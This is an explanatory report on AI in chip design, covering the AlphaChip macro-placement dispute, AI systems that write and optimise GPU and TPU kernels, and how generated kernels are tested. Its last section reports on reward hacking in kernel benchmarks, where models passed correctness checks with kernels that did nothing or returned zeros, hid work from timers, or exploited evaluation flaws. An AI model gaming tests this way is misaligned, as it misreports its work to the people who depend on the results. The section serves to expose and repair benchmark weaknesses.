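The dispute over AlphaChip is about whether it beats existing methods at equal effort. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, explains that a fair test would have to show better layouts in the same running time, equally good ones in less time, or both. Whoever runs the test also has to set up the older methods as carefully as the new one.

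The 2021 *Nature* paper compared AlphaChip with human layouts, the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing. Much of the argument since then has been about whether Google ran these comparisons fairly, and about a baseline the paper left out, the commercial placement software that chip companies buy.

### Simulated annealing as a baseline

Simulated annealing starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. If a change raises the cost by Δ, the program keeps it with probability

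P = e^(−Δ/T)

T is the temperature, which falls as the search goes on. If a swap raises the cost by 0.001, the program keeps it 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.005, 14% of the time at 0.0005, and almost never near the end. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search escape from a mediocre layout that no single change would improve. AlphaChip places each macro once per layout and can't move it afterward.

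A comparison can easily make annealing look bad, because the result depends on the starting layout, the kinds of change allowed, how fast the temperature falls and how many changes are tried. In the *Nature* paper, Google's annealing program could swap, shift and mirror macros.

### The study inside Google

A second group at Google, including the engineer Satrajit Chatterjee, thought this baseline was too weak. In the manuscript "Stronger Baselines", written with outside researchers, they gave the annealing program two more kinds of change it could make to a layout, a better starting layout and as much computing as AlphaChip. They tested the methods on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. According to Markov, annealing usually found better layouts in less time, and AlphaChip was about 20% worse on wire length on the public circuits. On one of them, its wires were 60% longer than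 RePlAce's.

Google declined to publish the manuscript in February 2022. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) quote a committee within the company that found the manuscript's conclusions "not scientifically backed by the experiments". They also say that they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results, and that these results beat the improved annealing program. The TPU blocks are private, so outsiders can't check which group ran AlphaChip properly on them.

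Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022, and he sued. He made his allegations under oath in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023). According to a summary in Communications of the ACM (2023), a computing society's magazine, he alleged that flaws in the method had biased the comparison towards AlphaChip and that a fair comparison gave "decidedly mixed" results. Google's side cites a declaration by one of its investigators, who said Chatterjee had told her he suspected fraud but had no evidence of it.

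In July 2023 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the case. According to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023), the judge thought Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in an illegal act. Such a ruling lets a claim proceed without deciding whether it is true. There is no public report of a verdict or settlement since, so the lawsuit hasn't resolved anything about the layouts.

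### The first outside test, and *Nature*'s inquiry

Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the Google paper for *Nature* and wrote an admiring introduction to it in the same issue. He then tried to reproduce the paper's results. Google had released code in January 2022, but *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, notes that the code came without the dataset and was not enough to reproduce the results. They had to reconstruct missing parts, with help from Google engineers.

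In March 2023 they reported that human experts and simulated annealing beat AlphaChip, Google's method, in most of their tests. They had trained AlphaChip from scratch on every design because Google had not released the twenty blocks it used for pre-training, a pre-trained model or, in their view, the pre-training code. Goldie and Mirhoseini objected that a learning system will naturally do worse if it has not been trained on other chips first.

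Markov's *The False Dawn* (2023) combined this evidence with that of the "Stronger Baselines" group, and he published a later version in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024. He also objected that the *Nature* paper's six-hour running time left out 48 hours of pre-training, and that Google had run RePlAce on clusters of cells, although the tool was designed to place individual cells. He added that the paper reported timing improvements for only five blocks and did not test whether they could be due to chance, even though timing varies a great deal between runs.

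Markov also accused Google of concealing that, before AlphaChip ran, the clustering software used rough positions for the circuit's parts from a commercial tool. The paper didn't mention this step. The San Diego group had found in 2023 that these positions improved some results by 7 to 10%. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was badly designed because it had put all the parts on one spot, which spoiled the clusters. When they left the positions out on a newer TPU block, the wire length barely changed. The San Diego group later repeated its test on a newer version of Ariane, and the layout made without the positions had wires about 5% shorter. Google was therefore right that the step made little difference, but the paper should have mentioned it.

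In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to Google's paper warning that the paper's performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. Kahng retracted his introduction the same month. Goldie and colleagues report that the inquiry ended in April 2024, after a second round of peer review, and quote an editor as saying that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the Google researchers describing the method in more detail. The decision let the paper stand but included no new comparison with commercial software.

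Goldie and colleagues pointed out that Markov's article presented "Stronger Baselines" as a separate evaluation without saying that he was one of its authors, and that it did not disclose his senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. By 2026 the ACM had attached an expression of concern to the article, saying that it was investigating the content and the transparency of his disclosures. The notice is not a finding against him. His undisclosed authorship does mean that his two main sources were less independent of him than they appeared. The San Diego results don't depend on his account, and anyone can check them against the group's data.

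### Google's objections and the second test

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google's researchers made four main objections to the 2023 test. Cheng and colleagues designed their updated assessment partly to answer these objections. A journal accepted the assessment in December 2025 after peer review.

| Google's objection | The 2023 test | The updated test |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch on every design | Started from the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and also tried its own pre-training |
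| Too little computing | 26 programs collecting training data and 8 graphics processors, against 512 and 16 in the *Nature* paper | 256 collecting programs and 8 graphics processors, with longer runs |
| Training stopped too early | Training was still unfinished or had gone wrong on at least four designs, according to Google | Up to 400 rounds of training instead of the 200 Google suggested, with repeat runs after failures |
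| Old chip technology | 45- and 12-nanometre designs | Added 7-nanometre designs, including Google's own version of Ariane |

The computing setup still didn't match the *Nature* paper's. Cheng and colleagues defend this by citing a 2022 paper in which Google engineers recommended a setup with eight graphics processors and found that more data collectors sped up training without improving the final result. The runs by Cheng's team were therefore slower than Google's, but the team compensated by running them for longer.

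The 7-nanometre designs only partly address the fourth objection. Most of them use an academic design kit instead of a real factory's process. Google's Ariane file is for a real process, but it lacks the timing and layout information needed to route the wires. Goldie and colleagues say they know of no open benchmarks for the most advanced processes, so no outsider could have fully met this objection.

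The updated test also used a better search method for annealing. Eighty copies of the program run in parallel with different random choices, and on Ariane each copy tries about 48 million changes. At nine points during the run, the software keeps the eight best layouts and copies them over the rest. The new method improved the layouts' cost score by up to 26% compared with the group's earlier annealing program, while using a quarter of the processors.

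This baseline is arguably stronger than the one available to Google's researchers in 2020. But its search method dates from 1994, and the question is whether AlphaChip improves on what engineers could already do.

There was good evidence that the San Diego group was running AlphaChip properly. On Google's Ariane design, the group's run from the pre-trained model reached a cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 of Google's best published run. Annealing reached 0.750, and its wires were 14% shorter, as estimated after cell placement.

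### The routed results

The main test covered three open designs: Ariane (133 macros), the four-core processor BlackParrot (220 macros), and part of the many-core design MemPool (324 macros). The researchers prepared each design in three chip technologies, making nine cases. After each method had placed the macros, the same commercial software placed the cells and routed the wires, so the researchers could compare finished layouts instead of proxy costs.

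Each pair of results for the 7-nanometre versions gives the total wire length in metres, followed by the sum of all timing misses in nanoseconds. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Ariane | BlackParrot | MemPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 1.03 / 184 | 11.38 / 2,044 | Training failed |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.01 / 105 | 8.88 / 1,449 | 27.21 / 629 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 / 141 | 7.27 / 425 | 26.90 / 941 |
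| RePlAce | 0.92 / 124 | 6.72 / 590 | 26.24 / 820 |
| Commercial placer (Cadence) | 0.84 / 146 | 6.10 / 240 | 23.26 / 225 |
| Human expert | 1.18 / 82 | 6.52 / 357 | 24.57 / 193 |

Google was right to insist on pre-training. Pre-training shortened the wires in AlphaChip's layout of BlackParrot by 22%, and AlphaChip couldn't produce a usable result on MemPool without it. The 2023 test therefore understated what AlphaChip could do on larger designs.

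Even when AlphaChip was pre-trained, the Cadence tool's wires were about 9% to 34% shorter in all nine cases. The human layouts also had shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip's in seven of the cases, and smaller total timing misses in all nine.

The comparison with annealing is closer. Annealing produced shorter wires in seven cases, but pre-trained AlphaChip had smaller total timing misses in more than half. Some of those timing differences may be due to chance. When the researchers trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the total timing miss ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, a wider range than the spread between methods in the Ariane column above. Wire length varied much less, from 0.99 to 1.03 metres in those nine runs and from 0.89 to 0.90 metres in ten runs of annealing, so annealing's advantage in wire length is unlikely to be due to chance.

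AlphaChip also used far more computing than the other methods. For the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, Cheng and colleagues count 21,507 processor-hours for pre-trained AlphaChip, 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the Cadence tool. They count one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors. At the cloud prices they quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36. These figures exclude the pre-training, which Google had already paid for. A company that used the same pre-trained model for many chips could spread that expense across them, but it would still pay for a run on each new design.

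### When the training failed

Training diverges when the program's error stops falling and the program never settles on a good layout. Training from scratch diverged on the 7-nanometre MemPool and on a version of Google's Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, but training that started from Google's pre-trained model did not. The enlarged Ariane is a fair test of size, because the addendum in *Nature* says Google has used AlphaChip in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. AlphaChip took 189 hours on the enlarged Ariane, while annealing took 10 and produced a layout that scored slightly better, with wires 12% shorter by the same pre-routing estimate.

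When AlphaChip was run twice on the same machine, with the same design and starting seed, one run converged and the other diverged. Annealing gave exactly the same layout each time for a given seed. An engineer therefore can't tell from one failed AlphaChip run whether the method is unsuitable for the design or the run was just unlucky.

The San Diego group's pre-training was less successful than Google's. The group made seven variants of MemPool by flipping the design or moving its outer connections, and pre-trained on five different selections of them. Training diverged for three of the selections at 45 nanometres, including the one with all seven variants, and for all five at 12 nanometres. The researchers leave open whether more computing or longer training would have fixed this. These failures show that Google's published instructions for pre-training don't reliably work for outsiders,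 but they are weak evidence of how well it works inside Google.

### Did AlphaChip optimise the right thing?

The proxy cost may be one reason for the poor results. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane with a proxy cost below 1 and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by wire length and total timing miss after routing. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for the total timing miss. If two of these layouts were picked at random, the one with the lower proxy cost would have shorter wires about 70% of the time and better timing about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

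Goldie and colleagues had already criticised an earlier version of this test. They argued that looking only at low-cost layouts leaves out most of the range, and that a proxy can be useful even if it is only weakly correlated with the goal. Both points have some merit, since a proxy that can't rank good layouts may still separate them from terrible ones, and restricting the range usually weakens a correlation. But an engineer designing a real chip chooses among good layouts, where this proxy gives little guidance on timing.

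Annealing's success is also limited evidence, because annealing minimised the same flawed proxy cost. Its lower cost in six of nine cases shows only that it minimised that measure better. The routed comparisons with Cadence's tool and the human experts are stronger evidence, because both did well on the finished layouts even though their proxy costs were usually worse.

### What use in real TPUs shows

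Google's best answer to these criticisms is that its own chip teams keep choosing AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, and that Google would never put worse layouts into a multibillion-dollar project to support a research paper. Markov suggests that Google might, arguing that companies often use their own tools even when others are better, and that many blocks don't affect the speed of the whole chip, so mediocre layouts for those blocks would do little harm.

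Markov offers no evidence that this happened. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find it useful, particularly since a bad layout would waste their time and money. But it can't show that another method would have done worse on the same blocks. The wire-length savings Google has published for three TPU generations are relative to its human experts, and an annealing program or a commercial tool might have saved as much.

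A blind study that Google ran in May 2020 is more informative. It compared AlphaChip with human experts and two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by final quality without knowing which method had made them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat the other on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. AlphaChip also produced the best layout more often than any other method.

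This is the kind of comparison that the *Nature* paper lacked, and it contradicts the San Diego results. But Google has published only the totals, and says that its software licences forbid public comparisons with the commercial tools. Readers don't know which tools they were, how carefully they were set up or how large the differences in quality were. Cadence has since let the San Diego group publish the scripts for its tests, so licences don't always prevent public comparisons.

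Both results could be true. AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks than on other designs because it learned from TPU blocks. Google engineers reported in 2022 that pre-training on earlier versions of a design improved the layouts somewhat, while pre-training on a varied set of TPU blocks only saved time. Chip teams revise a block many times before manufacture, so a program that had learned from an earlier version could have an advantage. The *Nature* paper made the broader claim that AlphaChip could apply its experience to chips it had never seen.

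Outsiders can only partly test that broader claim. They have the model that Google pre-trained on twenty TPU blocks, but not the blocks, so they can't repeat the pre-training or try AlphaChip on designs like those it learned from. As Markov points out, they also can't rule out that a public test design was in the training data, which would make AlphaChip look better than it is. The San Diego tests are good evidence that the released program doesn't beat the best existing tools on three open designs, but they don't establish how it compares with those tools on Google's own chips.

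Cheng and colleagues also tested the method as the *Nature* paper described it, but Google now recommends using a newer program, DREAMPlace, to position the clusters of cells after AlphaChip has placed the macros. The researchers left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison to evaluate reinforcement learning separately from a technique already known to work well. That is reasonable for judging the 2021 claims, but a company choosing a method today would want to know how the newer combination performs.

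### The missing public benchmarks

Results from Google on public designs would resolve much of the dispute. Anyone could see the inputs, run the competing methods and check the scores. Google would not have to reveal anything about its TPUs, and nobody could blame a poor AlphaChip result on an outsider's mistakes.

Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reports that the magazine asked Google and DeepMind for such results in 2024 and did not get them. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University who has compared placement programs for more than 20 years, used the San Diego group's results instead. Averaged over 18 chips, AlphaChip's wires were 35% longer than RePlAce's, and simulated annealing's were 17% longer than RePlAce's. These scores are for AlphaChip without pre-training, so they don't settle how well the current version would do.

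Goldie and colleagues reply that they did use public designs. The *Nature* paper included Ariane, and in a 2021 paper they tested their method on circuits from a 2015 placement contest. Markov objects that the contest circuits are a weak test of macro placement because they have only a handful of macros each. He prefers the IBM circuits from 2004, which have hundreds. Google's researchers consider designs for old chip technologies unrepresentative, because crowded wiring causes problems at lower densities on modern chips. The San Diego group's 7-nanometre designs, which are free to download, would be a reasonable compromise.

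By 2026, Google had still not published a comparison of AlphaChip with the leading methods on a standard set of public macro-placement designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful reproduction by outsiders in a journal or at a conference. On the public evidence, AlphaChip works, but commercial software produces shorter wiring with a tiny fraction of the computation. Only Google's own statements support the claim that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives on TPU blocks.

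### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate much more of chip design. Many chip companies are already "fabless", meaning they design chips but pay another company to manufacture them. Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future* describes the founders' aim as a "designless" industry, in which a company could order a custom chip without its own design team.

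The company also wants to improve AI models together with the chips they run on. In November 2026 it released a 65-billion-parameter language model, described in Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. A private version powers its chip-design platform, and the company calls the release a first step towards "closing the loop between models and the hardware that fuels them". The announcement reports a score of 80.5% on the coding benchmark TerminalBench 2.1 and a development cost of $32 million, but no results for chips designed on the platform.

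## How AI writes GPU kernels, and which are in use

Kernels can be rewritten at any time, unlike the layout of the chip they run on. Nearly all the computation in a training run happens inside kernels, so slow kernels make the run take longer or require more chips. Writing a good kernel for one type of chip takes two to eight weeks of expert effort, according to *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper from Meta, and a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months.

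### What makes a kernel fast

A modern AI chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *JAXBench*, a set of kernel-writing tasks for Google's chips, that one TPU v6e does up to 918 trillion operations per second but reads only 1.64 trillion bytes. To keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, a kernel has to do about 560 operations for every byte it fetches. A kernel that does fewer is called memory-bound, because it spends much of its time waiting for data, and one that does more is called compute-bound.

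Kernels reduce the waiting by using a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic units. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B, to get C. Each of the 16 entries of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so it needs eight numbers. A kernel that fetches each entry's eight numbers separately from main memory reads 16 × 8 = 128 numbers, although A and B contain only 32.

Tiling avoids some of this repetition. The kernel divides each matrix into four 2 × 2 tiles and computes C one tile at a time. The top-left tile is

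C₁₁ = A₁₁B₁₁ + A₁₂B₂₁

The kernel loads A₁₁ and B₁₁ into fast memory and multiplies them, then loads A₁₂ and B₂₁ and adds their product to the first. That takes 16 reads for four entries of C, or 64 for the whole matrix. The kernel does the same multiplications as before with half as many reads.

Larger tiles save more memory reads. For n × n matrices and tiles of side t, the kernel reads 2n³/t numbers. At two bytes per number, that is t/2 operations per byte, so the TPU v6e would need tiles about 1,120 numbers wide to reach 560 operations per byte. But the tiles have to fit in the fast memory, and a size that suits one matrix may leave awkward strips at the edges of another, so the best size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices.

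Fusion reduces memory traffic by combining several operations in one kernel. Neural networks often follow a matrix multiplication with smaller steps, such as adding a constant to each column and replacing negative numbers with zero. If every step has its own kernel, each one writes its whole result to main memory and the next one reads it back. A fused kernel does all the steps on each tile while it is still in fast memory. For two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices on the TPU v6e, the multiplication takes at least 1.2 milliseconds, and each separate step afterwards adds at least 0.16. Fusing two such steps into the multiplication could save about a quarter of the time the multiplication takes.

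These techniques help memory-bound kernels most. Tschand and colleagues compared kernels that experts had tuned by hand with those generated by XLA, Google's compiler, which already fuses many operations automatically. Attention is the operation that lets a Transformer relate each token to others. For one memory-bound form of attention, the expert kernel was 6.9 times as fast as XLA's. For plain matrix multiplication, the expert kernel was slightly slower.

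### The generation loop

Most AI systems that write kernels work in a loop:

1. A language model receives a trusted version of the operation and a description of the chip, and writes a kernel.
2. A compiler translates the kernel into machine instructions. If it fails, the error message goes back to the model.
3. A reference test rejects the kernel if its outputs differ from the trusted version's by more than a set tolerance.
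4. The system times the kernel on a real chip. Tschand and colleagues do five warm-up runs and take the median of the next 50.
5. The system stores the kernel with its time, and often with a profile that shows which parts were slow.
6. The model gets one or more of the stored kernels and tries to improve on them.

A wrong kernel can still pass the reference test.

Tschand and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by giving Google's Gemini 3 Flash model 144 attempts at each of 50 tasks. When the attempts were independent, the model produced correct kernels for 13 tasks and beat XLA on only one. When it received the errors and timings from its earlier attempts, it produced correct kernels for 32. Adding documentation about the chip and its programming language, Pallas, raised this to 48. Pallas is rare in training data, and without the documentation the model kept calling functions that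 don't exist. Compiler errors alone also don't explain many of the chip's rules, such as where each piece of data must be stored.

### AlphaEvolve's program database

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that edited a TPU circuit, uses a version of this loop for many kinds of code. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a function that scores each new version. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, the system then picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other past programs and their scores. A Gemini model replies with edits, each giving a block of existing code and its replacement. The original system used a fast model to produce many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ideas.

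Some evaluations take hours, so new programs go through quick tests first and move on to slower ones only if they do well. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that only correct, highly ranked programs return to the database.

A search that always edits the fastest program can get stuck, because a better design may be slower at first. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve keeps a varied set of good programs in its database. The database's design is based partly on MAP-Elites, a method that stores the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, and partly on island methods, which develop several populations separately. To test whether building on earlier programs helped, Google DeepMind ran a version that started from the same initial program every time. That version did worse on both tasks tried, though both were mathematical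 problems, not kernels.

### Training a model to write kernels

AlphaEvolve's loop improves the code while the language models stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that it writes better kernels on later tasks too. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 180 tasks. An incorrect kernel scored zero, and a correct one scored

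0.3 + (time of the PyTorch version ÷ time of the new kernel)

PyTorch is the standard software for building neural networks. A correct kernel scored 0.8 if it ran at half PyTorch's speed and 2.3 if it ran at twice PyTorch's speed.

The model had four attempts at a kernel in each training run and got feedback after each one. A failed attempt can lead to a good kernel later, so the researchers also gave each attempt credit for later scores, multiplied by 0.4 once for the next attempt, twice for the one after, and so on. If the first three attempts scored 0, 0.8 and 1.5, the first would get 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.56 from the next two. When the researchers trained on single attempts, the reward stopped rising after about 50 training steps.

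On 100 new tasks, training raised the share with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%. The average speed of the best kernels rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's, with failures counted as zero. Both results are based on the best kernel from 16 separate runs of eight attempts on each task. A typical single run of the trained model produced a correct kernel only 46% of the time.

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the results that match expert libraries or lead public rankings have come from searches using an unmodified general model. A search could also use a model trained to write kernels.

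### Kernels in use at Google and Meta

The clearest case of an AI system speeding up the training of its successors is AlphaEvolve's work on a matrix multiplication kernel for Google's Gemini models. AlphaEvolve wrote the rule that chooses the kernel's tile sizes and left the arithmetic unchanged, so a bad choice should make the kernel slower but not change what it computes. The system timed each proposed rule on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes Google had collected from the kernel's users. Google kept the other half to check that the rule also worked on shapes outside the search.

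Google DeepMind reports that the kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the previous one, which experts had designed, and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google has put the new rule into production. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about a fifth less time, so the two percentages are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of training time.

AlphaEvolve also made FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, 32% faster for one large model running on GPUs, by editing code that a compiler had already optimised. It made the steps before and after the kernel 15% faster. Google DeepMind says that human experts confirmed the final code, but doesn't say whether Google uses it. In its 2026 update, Google DeepMind called AlphaEvolve a core component of the company's infrastructure, but gave no newer figures for Gemini's kernels. It also reported that the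 payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, but didn't say how much of the gain came from kernels.

Meta uses its system, also called KernelEvolve, to write kernels for the models that choose which advertisements to show. The kernels run on NVIDIA and AMD chips and on Meta's own chip, MTIA. Language models have had no public MTIA code to train on, so the system looks up the chip's rules in a stored collection of documents. *KernelEvolve* reports that the system cuts development from weeks to hours and that its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. However, PyTorch's general-purpose code can be a weak baseline for unusual operations.

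At Meta, even a mediocre kernel can be valuable if it lets a whole model run on one chip. The company's advertising models use more than 200 operations to prepare their data. If one of these operations has no kernel for MTIA, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to systems that often have to answer within 100 milliseconds.

### Why one benchmark measures distance from the hardware limit

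A kernel's speedup over existing software depends heavily on how slow that software was. Suppose an operation takes 100 milliseconds in PyTorch and 10 with a new kernel, but the chip could do it in 1. The new kernel is ten times as fast as PyTorch, even though it runs at a tenth of the speed the chip allows.

NVIDIA's benchmark, described by Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, tries to account for this. It has 235 tasks from 124 AI models, all for the company's B200 chip. For each task, software estimates the shortest possible running time, which the benchmark calls the "speed of light":

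T_limit = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved ÷ memory speed)

A kernel's score compares its time with this limit and with a baseline:

S = (T_baseline − T_limit) ÷ [(T_kernel − T_limit) + (T_baseline − T_limit)]

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. Among kernels three times as fast as PyTorch, some had closed less than 20% of the gap to the limit and others more than 80%.

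The score still depends partly on the baseline software. In the example above, the new kernel would score 0.92 against the 100-millisecond baseline, but only 0.68 against a better, 20-millisecond one. NVIDIA therefore uses optimised baselines, which its own AI agents wrote, and may replace them as better ones appear. The limit is also an estimate that ignores the values in the data, so a kernel could beat it by exploiting repeated numbers. The benchmark's designers treat any result that beats the limit as a reason to check both the kernel and the estimate.

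### Benchmark results in late 2026

On Google's chips, AI-written kernels are now competitive with expert ones on many operations. The best method that Tschand and colleagues tried was a structured search with documentation. Its kernels averaged 1.36 times XLA's speed over the 50 tasks. On the eight tasks that had hand-tuned kernels, its kernels reached 1.60 times XLA's speed, while the experts' kernels reached 2.08 times.

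*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) then used a stronger Gemini model on the same benchmark. The system produced correct kernels for all 50 tasks and averaged 1.62 times XLA's speed. It beat XLA on 34 tasks, and the average counts the other 16 as ties. The table shows speeds relative to XLA for the eight tasks that have hand-tuned kernels.

| Operation | Hand-tuned | MaxKernel, best of five runs |
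|---|---|---|
| Flash attention | 2.47× | 2.37× |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40× | 2.51× |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26× | 3.87× |
| Sparse attention | 2.45× | 5.03× |
| Paged attention | 2.41× | 6.74× |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65× | 1.42× |
| Matrix multiplication | 1.03× | 1.03× |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | 1.69× | 2.39× |
| Average (geometric mean) | 2.43× | 2.69× |

MaxKernel's higher average comes largely from sparse and paged attention, and the experts still do much better on ragged paged attention. The exact margin is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives lower averages for the same comparison, 2.32 for MaxKernel and 2.02 for the experts. Wang and colleagues kept the hand-tuned kernels out of the system's reference documents, but the library that contains them is public, and the Gemini model may have been trained on it.

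As of 11 November 2026, Amazon's CompoundingKernel ranked first on all three leaderboards it had publicly entered in NVIDIA's benchmark. Qu and colleagues report that its kernels averaged 4.4 times the speed of the optimised baseline over 209 tasks. The estimated speed limit is about 10 times the baseline on two of the leaderboards and 38 times on the third, which covers low-precision arithmetic. Amazon's kernels averaged 4.0, 3.6 and 9.2 times the baseline on these leaderboards, so they are typically 2.5 to 4 times slower than the limit. Two of Amazon's kernels are slower than the baseline.

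The system runs more than a thousand copies of Claude Opus 5.5. For each task, one copy, the controller, reads an archive of every correct kernel found so far, chooses one to build on and tells other copies what to try. In one search, the best kernel was running at about ten times the baseline's speed when the controller ordered a new design for its attention step. The first version of that design ran at only 1.5 times the baseline. Two attempts later, another copy combined the new design with the best existing kernel and reached 14 times, and later kernels built on that one eventually reached 27 times. Nearly a third of the final kernels had an ancestor that was at least 10% slower than the best kernel available at the time.

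Qu and colleagues think the rate of reliable measurements limits their search more than the number of agents does. Early on, agents queued for chips that were busy only about 13% of the time, because each agent kept its chip reserved while it compiled code. Fixing this and several smaller problems raised the number of kernels evaluated per hour 3.6-fold.

Amazon has not yet tried the AI-written kernels in software that serves a real model, and it expects smaller gains there because such software already uses well-tuned kernels. The AI-written kernels would be hard to review by hand, since their median length is about 7,000 lines.

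## Testing and proving that a generated kernel is correct

Engineers can test a new kernel against slower code they trust, or try to prove it correct. Nearly all AI-written kernels are only tested, often on a handful of random inputs. Since 2025, several research groups have also used AI systems to help write the proofs.

### Why the reference test has a tolerance

In the usual reference test, an output a from the new kernel passes against the trusted version's output b when

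|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows a larger error on a larger output. If both are 0.0001, an output that should be 100 can be wrong by about 0.01.

The test can't require the kernel's output to match the trusted version's exactly, because computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic. The standard 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits, so just above 16,777,216 it can represent only even numbers. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s together first, the total is 16,777,218. A fast kernel splits a long sum among many threads, so it rarely adds the numbers in the same order as the trusted version.

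Even with a tolerance, the test can reject a correct kernel. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, tried a textbook kernel on one of the tasks in *KernelBench* (2025), a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. Each output was a sum of about a million products, which the kernel added from left to right. The kernel failed, with outputs that differed from PyTorch's by as much as 53.5. The researchers then changed only the summation method, to one that tracks the rounding error and corrects for it. The largest difference fell to about 0.03, and the kernel passed.

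Five AI-written matrix multiplication kernels failed because their programming language defaulted to a fast mode of the chip that keeps 10 binary digits of each input's fraction instead of 23. All five passed once the researchers switched them to full precision.

### A kernel that returns only zeros

A tolerance can also be far too loose. Softmax, which Transformers use in attention, turns a list of N numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1:

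yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) ÷ [exp(x₁) + … + exp(x_N)]

In KernelBench's softmax task, each list has 393,216 random numbers between 0 and 1. Every exponential is therefore between 1 and about 2.72, and their sum is at least 393,216, so no output can be larger than 2.72 ÷ 393,216, or about 0.000007. The test allows an error of 0.0001, so a kernel that fills its output with zeros always passes.

Shorter lists have the same problem if the tolerance is looser. With 16,384 inputs in the same range, no output can exceed about 0.00017, so an output of all zeros easily passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

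Martínez and Sorensen found that the task also accepts kernels with more ordinary faults. One skipped half of the outputs, and another stored every result one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct outputs are larger, these two kernels' errors reached 0.00077 and 0.00065, well above the tolerance. A third kernel lacked a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another.

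### Reward hacking and KernelBench's repairs

When KernelBench appeared in February 2025, most models got more than 70% of their kernels wrong, and even reasoning models got up to 55% wrong. Leading models now pass most of the tasks, so a high score means little unless the tests reliably catch incorrect kernels.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, the benchmark developers' account of their 2025 revision, lists several ways in which models passed without doing the task. In one, the kernel does nothing, but it can pass because the test program has just run the trusted version and the new kernel's output may be placed in the same memory, which still holds the right answer. The developers of Kevin, the kernel-writing model trained with reinforcement learning, had the same problem and changed their test to run the new kernel first. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had to correct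 its claims about its AI CUDA Engineer in 2025, after the system used a flaw in the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check.

Other hacks affect the timing. A GPU can run several queues of instructions at once, and a kernel can put its work in a queue that the timer doesn't measure. The measured time is then too short, even if the output is right.

A model can also call a ready-made library routine instead of writing a kernel. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) measured how often this happened when models were asked to write kernels in the FlyDSL language. Kimi-K2.6 produced correct results for 23 operations, but only 10 of its programs spent most of their running time in FlyDSL code. Calling a library is often good engineering, but it doesn't show whether the model can write the kernel.

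METR, the evaluation group, removed 43 faulty tasks when it re-evaluated the benchmark. In some, the correct outputs were smaller than 0.01, and in others they hardly depended on the inputs. For example, the average of a softmax's N outputs is always 1/N, so a program can return that constant without reading the data.

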